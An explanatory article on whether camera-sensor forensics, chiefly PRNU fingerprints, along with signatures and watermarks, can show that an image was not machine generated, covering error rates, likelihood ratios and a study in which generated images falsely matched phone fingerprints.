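# Can sensor forensics establish that an image was not machine generated?

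## What "not machine generated" can mean

Image forensics studies where a picture came from and what happened to it afterwards, as far as the file can show. Sensor forensics is the branch that looks for traces of a camera's light-sensitive chip. Examiners use these traces to link a photograph to a particular camera, for instance to check whether a picture found at a crime scene was taken with a suspect's phone. The traces might also help distinguish photographs from generated images. A generated image has content produced by a model rather than recorded from light by a sensor, so a picture with clear traces of a sensor ought to be a photograph.

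Inspecting a picture by eye is an unreliable way to tell whether it was machine generated. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures into real and generated, and they got 54% right. The 120 pictures were deliberately difficult, so the figure probably understates how well people do on an ordinary feed, but a forger would also pick difficult ones. Phone makers now advertise ways to show that a photo is real. Apple (2026) tells buyers of the iPhone 18 Pro that they can "prove the authenticity of a photo". But a picture can be free of machine generation in one sense and contain a great deal of it in another.

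### How a camera makes a picture, and how a generator does

A lens focuses light onto a chip with millions of pixels. Each pixel converts the light it receives into a voltage, which the camera records as a number. Most chips sit under a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, so each pixel measures only one colour. This grid of single-colour numbers is the raw data, which needs processing before it looks like an ordinary photograph.

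The camera's image signal processor, a piece of dedicated hardware, then turns the sensor's readings into the finished image. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) and *FreqAdapt* (2026) give nearly the same order of steps. The processor subtracts the reading that a pixel gives in total darkness and corrects for defective pixels. It then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing, so two of every three colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates. Next it reduces noise, which matters here because the traces that sensor forensics relies on are a kind of noise. It then applies white balance, colour correction, tone adjustment and sharpening, and finally compresses the image to JPEG or HEIF, which discards fine detail to save space.

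Phones often shoot several frames and merge them into one. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a list of codes the news industry uses to record how a picture was made, has had a separate entry for merged captures since September 2024. The entry covers merging by ordinary signal processing or by "non-generative AI".

That restriction is getting harder to satisfy. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto and Samsung, describes phone processors that contain generative modules, mostly for digital zoom and night shots. In one example, the zoom module sharpened a number plate that the lens could not resolve, and the letters R and M came out as A and N. In another, a low-light module improved a picture's appearance but made its QR code unreadable. Masud and colleagues regard most such inventions as harmless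 edges and textures, but a picture straight from the camera can still contain characters that were not in the scene.

*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) surveys the main designs of image generators. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that its developers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. Many models do this in a compressed representation, which a decoder network then expands into pixels. Flow-matching models learn a more direct path from noise to picture, and autoregressive models predict the picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. All of these designs calculate pixel values without using a lens or chip. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* summarises a talk by the forensic scientist Hany Farid, who uses this difference by checking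 whether the faint noise left in a picture behaves like a camera's or a generator's. He treats no single technique as perfect, and also checks shadows and vanishing points.

### Five claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a picture is "not machine generated" may mean any of these:

1. *This sensor*: one particular camera's sensor took the picture.
2. *Some sensor*: a camera took it, whichever one.
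3. *Unchanged*: nobody has altered it since.
4. *No generative step*: no generative model had a hand in it at any point.
5. *Real scene*: what the picture shows really stood before the lens.

If *this sensor* is true, then *some sensor* is true as well. Otherwise one claim can easily be true while another is false, and existing definitions draw the line between them in different places. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test set for detectors of generated images, has a prompt for general-purpose AI models that counts AI enhancement as fake, but not cropping, compression or colour changes. By that rule the number-plate picture is fake, although nobody edited it after the shutter closed. *Beyond Real or Fake* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rejects the two-way label and sorts pictures into four classes: camera-captured, retouched by AI, locally tampered with, and fully synthetic. *Verifying Provenance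 of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) separates provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully shows the world. The first four claims are about provenance. Only *real scene* is about authenticity in this sense, and it is usually the claim people care about.

Two examples show how widely the answers can differ: a photograph of a screen displaying a generated image, and a real photograph from which an AI tool has removed one object.

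| Claim | Photograph of a screen showing a generated image | Real photograph minus one object |
|---|---|---|
| This sensor | True | True except for the filled-in patch |
| Some sensor | True | True except for the filled-in patch |
| Unchanged | True, if nobody edits the file | False |
| No generative step | True inside the camera, false of what the screen showed | False |
| Real scene | A real screen, but no such scene | A real scene that did not look quite like this |

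The photographed screen is a real camera picture of generated content. By the strict definition it is not a generated image, since a sensor recorded it from light. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) combined both examples by editing a wallet out of a photograph, showing the result on a television and photographing the television. They also asked 43 students to tell original photographs from such recaptures (a recapture is a camera's picture of an existing picture). The students knew that recaptures were among the pictures and scored 50.15%, which is chance. They viewed every picture on the same laptop, and the researchers had made the recaptures by photographing large, high-quality televisions. Recaptures from a cheap screen would probably be easier to spot.

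For the missing object, the answers depend on which tool removed it. AI tools usually remove things by inpainting, which fills the chosen area with generated content. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) points out that a common type of inpainting model passes the whole picture through its encoder and decoder, which slightly changes every pixel, even those far from the edit. This weakens sensor traces everywhere. Other tools put the original pixels back outside the edited area, so the traces survive there. Two edits that look the same can therefore leave quite different evidence about *this sensor*.

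Knowing that an image went through a generative step also doesn't show how misleading it is. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes an attack in which someone uses an AI editor to erase something trivial from a genuine photograph and lets the tool add an accurate record of AI use. A website that displays only a short AI label will then make the genuine photograph look fake.

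### Three kinds of evidence

No two pixels respond to the same light with exactly the same strength. These small fixed differences, known as photo-response non-uniformity or PRNU, leave a faint, unintended pattern in the pictures that a sensor takes. An examiner can estimate this pattern, called the sensor fingerprint, from pictures known to come from one camera and look for it in a questioned picture. (Young and colleagues use "fingerprint" for something unrelated, a short code computed from a picture's content so that copies can be found.) The method directly tests whether a picture came from *this sensor*. It can help show that the picture came from *some sensor* only when the examiner has the right camera, or enough of its pictures, to compare with.

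Some cameras are now designed to sign a picture cryptographically when it is taken, using a key held in the device. The usual format is C2PA, an industry standard whose signed records are publicly called Content Credentials. A valid signature shows who signed the data and that the data have not changed since. Young and colleagues stress that this does not prove the content is true, because trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

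A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in each image it makes so that someone with the right detector can recognise the image later. Finding a watermark is evidence that a generative step took place, but a missing watermark is weak evidence that none did, because people who want to deceive can use openly available models that add no mark. At present, a missing signature is equally weak evidence that an image was generated, since most genuine photographs have none.

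### Error rates and the likelihood ratio

Evidence of this sort is rarely conclusive, so its strength should be expressed as a number. Suppose an examiner has a phone and a test that returns "match" or "no match". She tries it on 1,000 pictures that the phone took, and 900 match. She tries it on 10,000 pictures from elsewhere, and 10 match. The true positive rate, the share of the phone's pictures that match, is 90%. The false positive rate, the share of other pictures that match, is 0.1%.

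The likelihood ratio combines the two. It is how many times more probable a finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a match, the ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.001, or 900. For a missing match, it is 0.10 divided by 0.999, or about one tenth. In this example, a match is strong evidence that the phone took the image, while a missing match is only moderate evidence that it didn't.

A ratio of 900 does not mean that the phone took the picture with odds of 900 to 1. Those odds also depend on what the examiner had reason to believe beforehand:

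$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

If 9,000 other phones were equally plausible sources, the odds start at 1 to 9,000 and rise to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If there was only one other phone, the odds start even and rise to 900 to 1.

The same idea applies when a test gives a score instead of a yes or no. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (2020) describes the procedure for traces such as shoe prints. The examiner models how scores are distributed when the suspected source is the right one and how they are distributed for other sources, then compares the two distributions at the observed score. A score just above a threshold then counts for less than one far above it.

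Much depends on what goes into the "other sources". A false positive rate measured on other people's holiday pictures does not show how often generated images would pass, still less forgeries built to pass. Nebioglu and colleagues found a similar problem in a neighbouring field, detectors that use only the pixels. One commercial service, Hive Moderation, caught 83% of pictures with an inpainted patch. When the researchers restored the original pixels around each patch and left the generated content alone, it caught 10%. Both rates are correct, but they apply to different populations of pictures, and in a real case the examiner isn't told which population the picture belongs to.

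### The two arguments

The case for sensor fingerprints as proof of a photograph rests on four premises:

- Uniqueness: a sensor's pattern belongs to it alone.
- No stray matches: a picture that the sensor did not take does not match its fingerprint.
- Survival: the pattern outlasts ordinary processing.
- No transplant: nobody can put the pattern into a picture by other means.

If all four premises hold, a match shows that this sensor took the picture, and a missing match shows that it did not. The negative conclusion depends mainly on the survival premise, and the positive one on the other three. The statistical test alone establishes neither conclusion. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) describes the test as a choice between two hypotheses, that the picture contains the sensor's pattern and that it does not. Inferring from the pattern's presence that the picture came from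 the camera requires the premises.

*Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) states the traditional view that PRNU is a unique and persistent pattern in each photo a camera takes. But *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) describes modern smartphones whose processing undermines that uniqueness, and *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) starts from the fact that a forger can transplant the pattern into another image. Even a flawless PRNU argument can only establish which sensor took the photo, not what was in front of the lens, so a photo of a generated image on a screen would still pass.

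The case for signatures has a premise for exactly that:

- Key custody: only the camera holds the signing key.
- Honest input: the camera signs only what its sensor recorded.
- Direct view: the sensor recorded the scene and not a picture of it.
- Attachment: the proof stays with the picture.

Together these would establish *some sensor*, *unchanged* and *real scene*, far more than a fingerprint can. Whether they also establish *no generative step* depends on when the camera signs. Apple (2026) explains in a technical account of its new system that signing raw sensor values does not give a viewable picture, so earlier systems sign at the end of processing. A signature at that point also covers anything the phone's software has invented, such as altered number plates. In Apple's system, the sensor signs its data immediately, and servers that Apple controls develop the picture afterwards.

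Cryptography can do least to establish the premise of direct view. YouTube shows a "Captured with a camera" label on videos with suitable signed data, but warns on its help page that someone could get the label by filming a screen.

Attachment fails differently from the other three. A stolen key, a false input or a photographed screen puts a valid signature on a misleading picture. A lost signature leaves a genuine photograph with no signed record of its origin, which happens often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that strip the record.

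## How sensor noise ties a picture to one camera

The sensor's pattern is part of the pixel values, so it remains when a website strips the signed record from a picture. The pattern is very faint, varying by about one grey level on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), while a scene may vary by a hundred or more. Most of the method therefore consists of removing the scene and several other kinds of noise.

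### Where the pattern comes from

Fridrich's *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic* gives two reasons why some pixels respond to light more strongly than others. Imperfect manufacturing makes their light-sensitive areas differ slightly in size, and uneven silicon makes some pixels turn a larger share of the photons that reach them into electrons. Both common types of camera chip, CCD and CMOS, have these flaws.

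The flaws change the share of light that a pixel converts, so the error grows with the amount of light. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive reads one grey level too high where the true value is 100, and two levels too high where it is 200. In total darkness it makes no error, so a night scene carries little of the fingerprint. The pattern also disappears in overexposed areas, such as a burnt-out sky, where every pixel is full and gives the same maximum reading.

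A sensor has other fixed faults. Heat frees a few electrons in each pixel even when no light falls on it, and a "hot" pixel, which produces far too many, shows up as a bright dot. Kurosawa used such dots to identify video cameras in 1999, but the clips had to contain some dark frames, whereas PRNU works in ordinary daylight pictures. The rest of the noise is mostly random. For example, the number of photons reaching a pixel varies from moment to moment. This random noise differs in every picture, so it can't be used to identify a camera.

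To show how weak the pattern is, Fridrich (2009), in *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods*, averaged 120 evenly lit pictures from a four-megapixel Canon G2. Averaging suppresses the random noise and keeps what is the same in every picture. At a brightness of 128, the remaining pattern had a variance of 0.5, so a typical pixel was off by about 0.7 grey levels, or 0.55% of its brightness. The pattern's strength differs a lot between camera models.

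### Estimating the fingerprint

Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, a review of the field, gives the model on which nearly all of this work relies:

$$I = I_0(1 + K) + \text{noise}$$

Here $I$ is the recorded picture, $I_0$ is what a perfect sensor would have recorded, and $K$ holds one number for each pixel, such as 0.01 for a pixel that is 1% too sensitive or −0.01 for one that is 1% too weak. Each pixel is calculated separately. The model leaves out most of what a camera does between sensor and file, such as estimating the missing colours and adjusting the tones. Fridrich accepts this because one rough model that suits almost any camera is more practical than a precise model of each.

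The examiner starts by removing the scene. A denoising filter $F$ makes a smoothed copy of the picture, and subtracting the copy leaves the noise residual:

$$W = I - F(I)$$

Most researchers still use the wavelet filter from the earliest papers. *Using Wavelet Domain Fingerprints to Improve Source Camera Identification* (Tian, Nunes and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The filter separates a picture into coarse and fine detail and measures how much the fine detail varies around each point. It shrinks the detail towards zero where the variation is no larger than noise would produce, and leaves it alone where the variation is much larger, since that is probably a real edge. Some of the scene always ends up in the residual, especially around edges and in busy textures, so a picture of gravel is harder to match than a picture of a wall.

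A single residual consists mostly of other noise, so the examiner combines the residuals of several pictures from the same camera. A plain average would work, but bright pictures contain more of the pattern and deserve more weight. To see how much more, divide a residual by its picture. The result is $K$ plus the other noise divided by the brightness, so doubling the brightness halves the error. The best weight for a measurement is one over its squared error, which here means the squared brightness. Averaging with those weights gives

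$$\hat{K} = \frac{\sum_l W_l I_l}{\sum_l I_l^2}$$

where $l$ runs over the pictures. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the other noise follows a bell curve, it is the value of $K$ that makes the observed residuals most probable.

Suppose the pictures have a brightness of 100 and the other noise in the residual is typically 5 grey levels. One picture then gives each pixel's sensitivity with a typical error of 5%, which is too large to measure differences of 1%. Twenty pictures reduce the error to 1.1%, and a hundred reduce it to 0.5%. Smooth, bright pictures have less other noise and more signal, so an examiner needs fewer of them. Fridrich recommends blurred shots of a bright cloudy sky, and estimates that about half as many of these are needed as of ordinary pictures.

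The average also collects everything else that repeats from picture to picture, including marks that many cameras share. The chip may read out one row slightly higher than the next, and the software that fills in missing colours works on a regular grid. Two cameras of the same model would then look related because they share a design. Most of these marks form regular stripes, so the examiner subtracts each row's average from that row of the estimate, then does the same for the columns. In a row of 1,000 pixels, random differences of 1% average out to about 0.03%, so the subtraction removes the stripe and hardly changes the fingerprint. A further filter, which works on the frequencies in the estimate, suppresses regular structure that the subtraction missed. In her Canon tests, Fridrich found that skipping the cleaning could raise the number of false matches substantially. The stripes can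 also show which model of camera took a picture.

### Scoring a questioned picture

The examiner now has a fingerprint and a picture of unknown origin. She computes the picture's residual and multiplies the fingerprint by the picture's brightness, because the pattern should be stronger in the bright parts. She then correlates the residual with the scaled fingerprint, which gives a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely their values rise and fall together.

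Take a picture of one million pixels with a mean brightness of 100, from a sensor whose pixels differ by 1%. The pattern then amounts to one grey level at a typical pixel. Let the other noise in the residual be 5 levels, and suppose for now that the examiner knows the fingerprint exactly. The expected correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.196$$

Two unrelated patterns of a million pixels correlate by chance at only about 0.001, which is one over the square root of a million. The observed correlation is small in absolute terms, but it is nearly 200 times the chance level.

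The peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE, turns this comparison into a score. The examiner slides the fingerprint across the residual and calculates the correlation at every shift. When the two are out of step, each pixel meets the wrong entry in the fingerprint and only chance agreement remains. The PCE is the squared correlation at the correct position divided by the average squared correlation at the shifts away from it:

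$$\text{PCE} = \frac{\rho(\text{aligned})^2}{\text{average of } \rho(\text{shifted})^2} \approx \frac{0.196^2}{0.001^2} \approx 38{,}000$$

The division matters because the same correlation is stronger evidence when it comes from more pixels. A correlation of 0.01 is ten times the chance level for a million pixels and gives a PCE of 100. For a fragment of 10,000 pixels it is exactly the chance level, and the PCE is 1. Kirchner notes that with the PCE, examiners don't need to set a separate threshold for each sensor. Squaring discards the sign, but a negative correlation is not evidence of a match, so *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that restores the sign.

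The same arithmetic shows what weakens a match. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Expected PCE |
|---|---|
| None | 38,000 |
| Fingerprint estimated from 20 pictures | 17,000 |
| Fingerprint estimated from 5 pictures | 6,400 |
| Pixel differences of 0.55%, as in the Canon G2 | 12,000 |
| Busy texture, with other noise of 20 levels | 2,500 |
| Dark picture, mean brightness 20 | 1,600 |
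| Nearly black picture, mean brightness 4 | 64 |

Even with a poor fingerprint or a dim picture, the score is far above the usual threshold of 60. Real pictures score lower than the example. Fridrich tested five uncompressed pictures from the Canon G2, each trimmed slightly. They scored between about 3,100 and 14,600, although they had more than three times as many pixels as the example. The picture with the most texture scored lowest. Compression lowers the scores further.

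If the shifted correlations behave like random draws from a bell curve, as Fridrich assumes in her false-alarm calculation, a picture the camera didn't take would pass 60 by chance at a given position about once in 200 trillion attempts. This figure covers only accidental agreement and doesn't account for two cameras whose pictures have something in common.

The comparison requires the picture and the fingerprint to line up pixel by pixel. If the picture has been cropped, the examiner can look for the highest correlation among all the shifts. If it has been resized, she has to try many sizes as well. Each extra attempt adds a chance of a false match, so the threshold has to rise a little. In Fridrich's tests it rose from 45 to 56 as the search grew, to keep the calculated false-match rate at one in 100,000. Fridrich tried the search on 720 Canon G2 pictures, taken over four years, that she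 had randomly cropped, shrunk and compressed. It missed two, both highly textured. None of 915 pictures from more than a hundred other cameras reached the threshold, and the highest scored 42.5.

### From nine cameras to a million pictures

The method comes from Binghamton University in New York. In *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) tested it on about 320 pictures from nine consumer cameras. In the university's announcement, *Research links digital images, cameras*, Barker (2006) compared it to matching a bullet to a gun by the scratches on the bullet. Fridrich said there that defendants in child abuse cases tended to argue that somebody else's camera had taken the pictures, or that the pictures "are not of real children".

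From the beginning, the inventors presented the method in their patent descriptions as a way to prove that an image came from a particular camera and was not computer generated. Fridrich wrote in a 2009 report that a fingerprint in a picture indicates that it is "not a computer rendering". At that time, the alternative to a photograph was computer graphics or a montage. She also described the method's first use in a court case, in which she and Goljan assisted a Scottish law enforcement agency that needed to know whether one picture came from the same camera as some others.

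In *Determining image origin and integrity using sensor noise* (2008), Chen, Fridrich and colleagues gave the method a firmer statistical basis, with the weighted estimate and the subtraction of rows and columns. They also used the fingerprint to find altered regions. If somebody pastes new content into a photograph, the fingerprint should be missing from that patch, so the examiner can test one small block at a time. A block of 128 by 128 pixels has a chance correlation of about 0.008, still far below the 0.196 in the example. But a dark or heavily textured block also has a low correlation when nobody has altered it. Chen and colleagues therefore built a predictor that estimates, from a block's brightness and texture, how strong the correlation should be. The test cannot detect some changes. Fridrich's report gives the example of recolouring a stain to look like blood, which leaves the fingerprint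 in place.

A test on nine cameras is too small to measure an error rate of around one in ten thousand. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) reports a test on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, since buying thousands of cameras and taking the pictures was impractical. With a PCE threshold of 60, the method attributed 97.62% of the pictures to the right camera, and its false positive rate was 2.4 in 100,000. This result made 60 the customary threshold.

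Those two rates give a match a likelihood ratio of about 41,000, measured against photographs from other cameras. The test could not have included today's generated images. One false match in 42,000 pictures is rare, but it is billions of times more frequent than the bell curve predicts, so practically none of the false matches on Flickr can have been accidents of random noise. Either the pictures shared some pattern that the cleaning had not removed, or some of them were sorted under the wrong camera, which is a real possibility because the researchers never handled the cameras. In both cases, a higher PCE, such as 200, makes a coincidence even less likely but does not give the extreme certainty that the formula implies, because the false matches had other causes.

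The test also reflects the cameras of its time. In 2009 a camera usually made one exposure and processed it fairly simply. Phones now merge several frames, correct lens distortion and shift parts of the picture to align them, so a pixel in the file may no longer correspond to a single pixel on the sensor. The first large PRNU study on smartphones, *Camera Fingerprinting Authentication Revisited*, came only in 2020. On 30 latest-generation phones, Loison and colleagues found that a threshold of 60 no longer separates matches from non-matches.

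### A harder test with newer cameras

*PRNU-Bench* (Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu, 2025) introduced a test set from more recent devices, some released in 2024. It contains 12,960 pictures from 126 sensors in phones, tablets, webcams, an action camera and a mirrorless camera. The paper calls its evaluation "in-the-wild", but every picture was taken in an office, about fifty from one side and fifty from the other with each sensor. The fingerprints come from one side and the questioned pictures from the other. Since all the cameras photographed the same room, a program cannot recognise a camera by the places it photographed.

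The researchers trained a neural network on 50 sensors and tested on the other 76. They estimated each fingerprint from only five pictures, compared every questioned picture with all the fingerprints, and counted how often the right sensor matched best. Guessing would be right about once in 76 attempts. The classic method, for which they cite the Flickr paper, picked the right sensor for 29% of the pictures. Replacing the old filter with a modern neural denoiser called Restormer raised this to 59%. Their own system, in which a second network compares the fingerprint with the residual, reached 74%.

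The 97.62% and 29% figures measure different things. The Flickr test checked whether a picture passed a threshold for its own camera. In PRNU-Bench the right camera also has to match the picture better than 75 others, and the conditions are much harsher. Croitoru and colleagues tried the same procedure on the Dresden collection, an older set of pictures from 73 cameras made between 2004 and 2009, and the classic method found the right camera for 44% of the pictures. Those cameras are from the same period as the Flickr test, so a large part of the gap between the two figures must come from the procedure and not from newer cameras.

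Resizing probably did more damage than having only five reference pictures, which still gave a PCE of 6,400 in the worked example. The researchers shrank the pictures to at most 1,400 by 1,400 pixels before comparing them, although a typical phone in the set records 3,024 by 4,032. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens the fingerprint because it consists of differences between them. With the Restormer denoiser and plain correlation, the right sensor ranked first for 59% of the pictures at 1,400 pixels a side, 41% at 1,024 and 13% at 768.

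The error rates in PRNU-Bench are therefore closer to what someone would get with a handful of old pictures and reduced copies, a common situation online, than to those of a careful examiner with full-size files and a good fingerprint. The gain from better software is encouraging for the method, because finding the right sensor two and a half times as often in the same files means that much of the pattern was still there and the classic filter was failing to extract it.

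### What the examiner must have

The approach Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan describe in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise* assumes that the examiner has the camera or other pictures known to come from it. The recommended number of pictures varies with their quality. Kirchner considers a handful of evenly lit ones sufficient in most cases. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, recommends 10 to 20, and Fridrich's report recommends 20 to 50 if they show ordinary scenes.

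Having the camera is better because the examiner can then photograph the sky herself, at full resolution, and know where each picture came from. A newsroom that receives a picture from a photographer can ask to borrow the camera. Other pictures from the same sender are weaker evidence, because the examiner has only the sender's word that they came from that camera, and the sender controls both sides of the comparison. If one generator had made all the pictures and left some regular trace in each, the estimate would include that trace as if it were a sensor's pattern.

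The method needs a reference pattern to compare with the picture's noise residual. A sensor's pattern looks like random noise, so an examiner can't tell from the residual alone that some unknown sensor produced it. The method therefore can't be used on an anonymous picture from social media unless the police or a newsroom already suspects a particular device.

Fridrich describes a partial way round this, called device linking, in which the examiner compares the residuals of two pictures to see whether they came from the same camera. The test is weaker because a single picture serves as the fingerprint. In the worked example, the expected PCE falls from 38,000 to about 1,500. Fridrich tried device linking on eight cameras, with ten pictures from each. With files of the best quality, it recognised between 91% and 100% of the pairs from each camera. After fairly strong JPEG compression, it still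 recognised every pair from one Olympus but only 4% of the pairs from a Canon. A successful link shows only that two pictures share a source, so the examiner must still identify that source from other evidence.

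## What a match or a missing match proves

The Flickr test supports the premise that a picture won't match a camera that didn't take it, but only for photographs. People who doubt a picture today often suspect that no camera took it, so a separate test is needed to measure how often generated images match a phone.

### Generated images against 22 phones

*Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) compared images from two popular generators with the fingerprints of real phones. Klier and Baier made 51 test images with ChatGPT 5 and 99 with Adobe's Firefly Image 4, most of them photorealistic. The phones came from a public 2021 collection of 550 pictures taken with 22 phones of 17 models. They estimated each phone's fingerprint from its evenly lit pictures and ran the standard procedure with the Flickr researchers' code. Where an image and a fingerprint differed in size, the program added zeros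 to make up the difference, tried all the shifts and kept the highest score.

At the customary threshold of 60, every ChatGPT 5 image matched every phone, and the false positive rate for Firefly was 61%. No phone was immune. A Xiaomi Mi Note 10 gave the highest scores, always above 100. The Huawei, Samsung and Apple phones that earlier research had found prone to false matches did not stand out, so the trouble probably lay in the generated images. (The paper's list of image sizes and one of its captions disagree about which generator made the larger files, so the counts of 51 and 99 may have changed places. The percentages don't depend on this.)

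Klier and Baier found the cause while checking a different result. They had also computed "fingerprints" for the generators, using three images for each image size. Images from the same generator at the same size scored implausibly high against these fingerprints, with a median of about 61,000 for Firefly and 549,000 for ChatGPT 5. In all these comparisons, the correlation peaked at the last pixel in one corner, where it was about ten million times as large as in the surrounding area.

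The paper does not explain how a corner raises the score against an unrelated phone, but the arithmetic suggests a possible way. A correlation sums one product per pixel. If one pixel of the residual is far larger than the others, its product dominates the sum, and the result at each shift depends mainly on which fingerprint entry lies under that pixel. The search then picks the shift with the most extreme entry. An entry eight times the typical size would give a PCE of about 64, enough for a "match" between two unrelated patterns.

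When Klier and Baier repeated the comparisons with only the central 512 by 512 pixels, the false positive rate fell to zero for both generators on all 22 phones. The remaining scores look like chance. A search over 262,144 shifts should produce a highest score of about 22 even between unrelated patterns, and the median scores between the generators' fingerprints and unrelated cropped pictures were between 21.6 and 22.5.

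Klier and Baier conclude that cropping does not reduce correct matches, but their figures come from generated images, which still scored 3,400 and 85,000 when compared with the generator that made them. For a phone picture, the expected PCE falls with the number of pixels, and cropping a 12-megapixel picture keeps only one pixel in 46, so its expected score falls by a factor of 46. Most pictures would still score high enough to match. The nearly black picture from the earlier example would score about 780 at 12 megapixels but 17 after cropping, and the examiner would miss a true match. If the corner is the whole problem, trimming a narrow border ought to be enough, though Klier and Baier tried only one crop size.

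The experiment's stated limitations are its small sample, narrow range of pictures and outdated phones. Two generators also can't represent all of them, and the next version of either could lose this anomaly or acquire another. The experiment still shows that an examiner who follows the 2009 procedure exactly can get a match for an image that no sensor recorded, even when nobody has tried to fool the test.

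### How much a match is worth

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular phone took a picture, which is odds of 1 to 99. If the test then finds a match, the Flickr likelihood ratio of about 41,000 raises the odds to about 410 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%.

If the alternative is an uncropped Firefly image, the ratio is the Flickr true positive rate, 0.976, divided by the Firefly match rate, 0.61, or 1.6. The odds move from 1:99 to 1.6:99, which is a probability of 1.6%, so she has learned almost nothing. If the alternative is a ChatGPT 5 image, the ratio is slightly below one, because all the generated images match while about 2% of the phone's own pictures do not. The 97.6% comes from the cameras of 2009, but even if the phone's own pictures always matched, the ratio for Firefly would be only 1.64.

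Real cases lie between these extremes because the investigator seldom knows whether the alternative is another camera or a generator. The false positive rate is then an average over both kinds of image. In the table, Firefly images make up a growing share of the alternatives.

| What the picture could be, if the phone did not take it | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a match | Probability that the phone took it, starting from 1% |
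|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph from another camera | 0.0024% | 41,000 | 99.8% |
| The same, with 1 generated image in 1,000 | 0.063% | 1,500 | 94% |
| 1 generated image in 100 | 0.61% | 160 | 62% |
| 1 generated image in 10 | 6.1% | 16 | 14% |
| A Firefly image | 61% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| A ChatGPT 5 image | 100% | 0.98 | 1.0% |

If one image in a thousand is generated, a match carries 26 times less weight than if none were. The old error rate can therefore be correct and still mislead. Generated images cause nearly all the false matches, so their share matters more than anything the Flickr test measured. Klier and Baier fear a case in which somebody generates child abuse images to incriminate another person and the standard procedure then ties the images to the accused's phone.

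Cropping fixes most of the problem, but the experiment is too small to re-establish the earlier likelihood ratio of 41,000. There were no false matches among the 150 generated images, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to 2%. At a rate of 2%, the ratio is about 49, and a match raises the investigator's initial 1% probability to 33%. The true rate is probably far lower, because the cropped images' scores were so close to pure chance. Showing a ratio of 41,000 by counting would take more than 100,000 generated images with no false match.

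### Why a missing match does not point to a generator

A missing match can have several innocent causes. Often the camera is unavailable, or the one available is the wrong one. *Vakbijlage Herkomst van beelden* (2025), a leaflet that the Netherlands Forensic Institute, the Dutch state laboratory, includes with its reports to explain its methods, says that current phones often contain two or even five sensors and that the examiner has to include them all. A reference from the main camera will not match a selfie. The institute also describes moving the sensor of a broken phone into a working one of the same model to take reference pictures. The fingerprint stays with the sensor, so a repair that replaces the camera module also replaces the fingerprint.

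A match can also be missing because the sensor's pattern was removed from a picture that the camera did take. The leaflet lists heavy compression by social media and the addition of a watermark among the things that can remove it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), a guideline for examiners from the American Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, states that a lack of support for a camera does not rule out that the camera took the picture.

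Suppose a stranger sends a newsroom a picture and lends the editor the phone that supposedly took it. Before the test, the editor thinks it 50% likely that the phone took the picture, 40% likely that another camera did, and 10% likely that the image is generated. She crops properly, so that pictures from other cameras or generators don't match by mistake, and finds no match. If 2.4% of the phone's own pictures fail to match, as on Flickr, the probabilities become 2% for the phone, 78% for another camera and 20% for a generated image.

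The missing match makes the stranger's claim very doubtful. But the odds between another camera and a generator are still 4 to 1, because a missing match was equally likely with either. The probability that the image was generated doubled only because the claimed camera was largely ruled out. If the picture had been through a messaging app that destroys the pattern in half of all files, the missing match would be weaker evidence, and the probabilities would be 33% for the claimed camera, 53% for another camera and 13% for a generator.

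A missing match is therefore useful against a specific claim, such as "I took this with that phone", and only when the pattern should have survived. An anonymous picture comes with no such claim to test. In the uncropped test, all the ChatGPT 5 images matched, so a missing match would even be evidence that ChatGPT 5 had not made the file.

Likewise, an image that doesn't match a generator's fingerprint may still have come from that generator. Klier and Baier found that a fingerprint matches only images of the same size as those it was computed from. Firefly images of another size had a median score of 32 against Firefly's own fingerprint, about the same as smartphone photographs.

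Generator fingerprints can also mislead an examiner whose only reference is the sender's other pictures. A sender who supplied four ChatGPT 5 images of the same size, three as samples from "his camera" and one as the news picture, would probably pass the test, even after cropping.

### Looking for sensor noise in general

Most people who worry about generated images want to know whether an image came from any camera sensor, not whether it came from a particular one. A few forensic methods try to test this directly by checking whether the image's noise behaves like camera noise of any kind. Farid's check of the residual, which PetaPixel describes, is one of these.

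A fingerprint consists of millions of numbers peculiar to one sensor chip, and there is no reason to expect a generator to reproduce them. A generic test needs a trait that all cameras leave and no generator does, but a generator can learn the general traits of camera noise because they are in nearly every photograph it is trained on.

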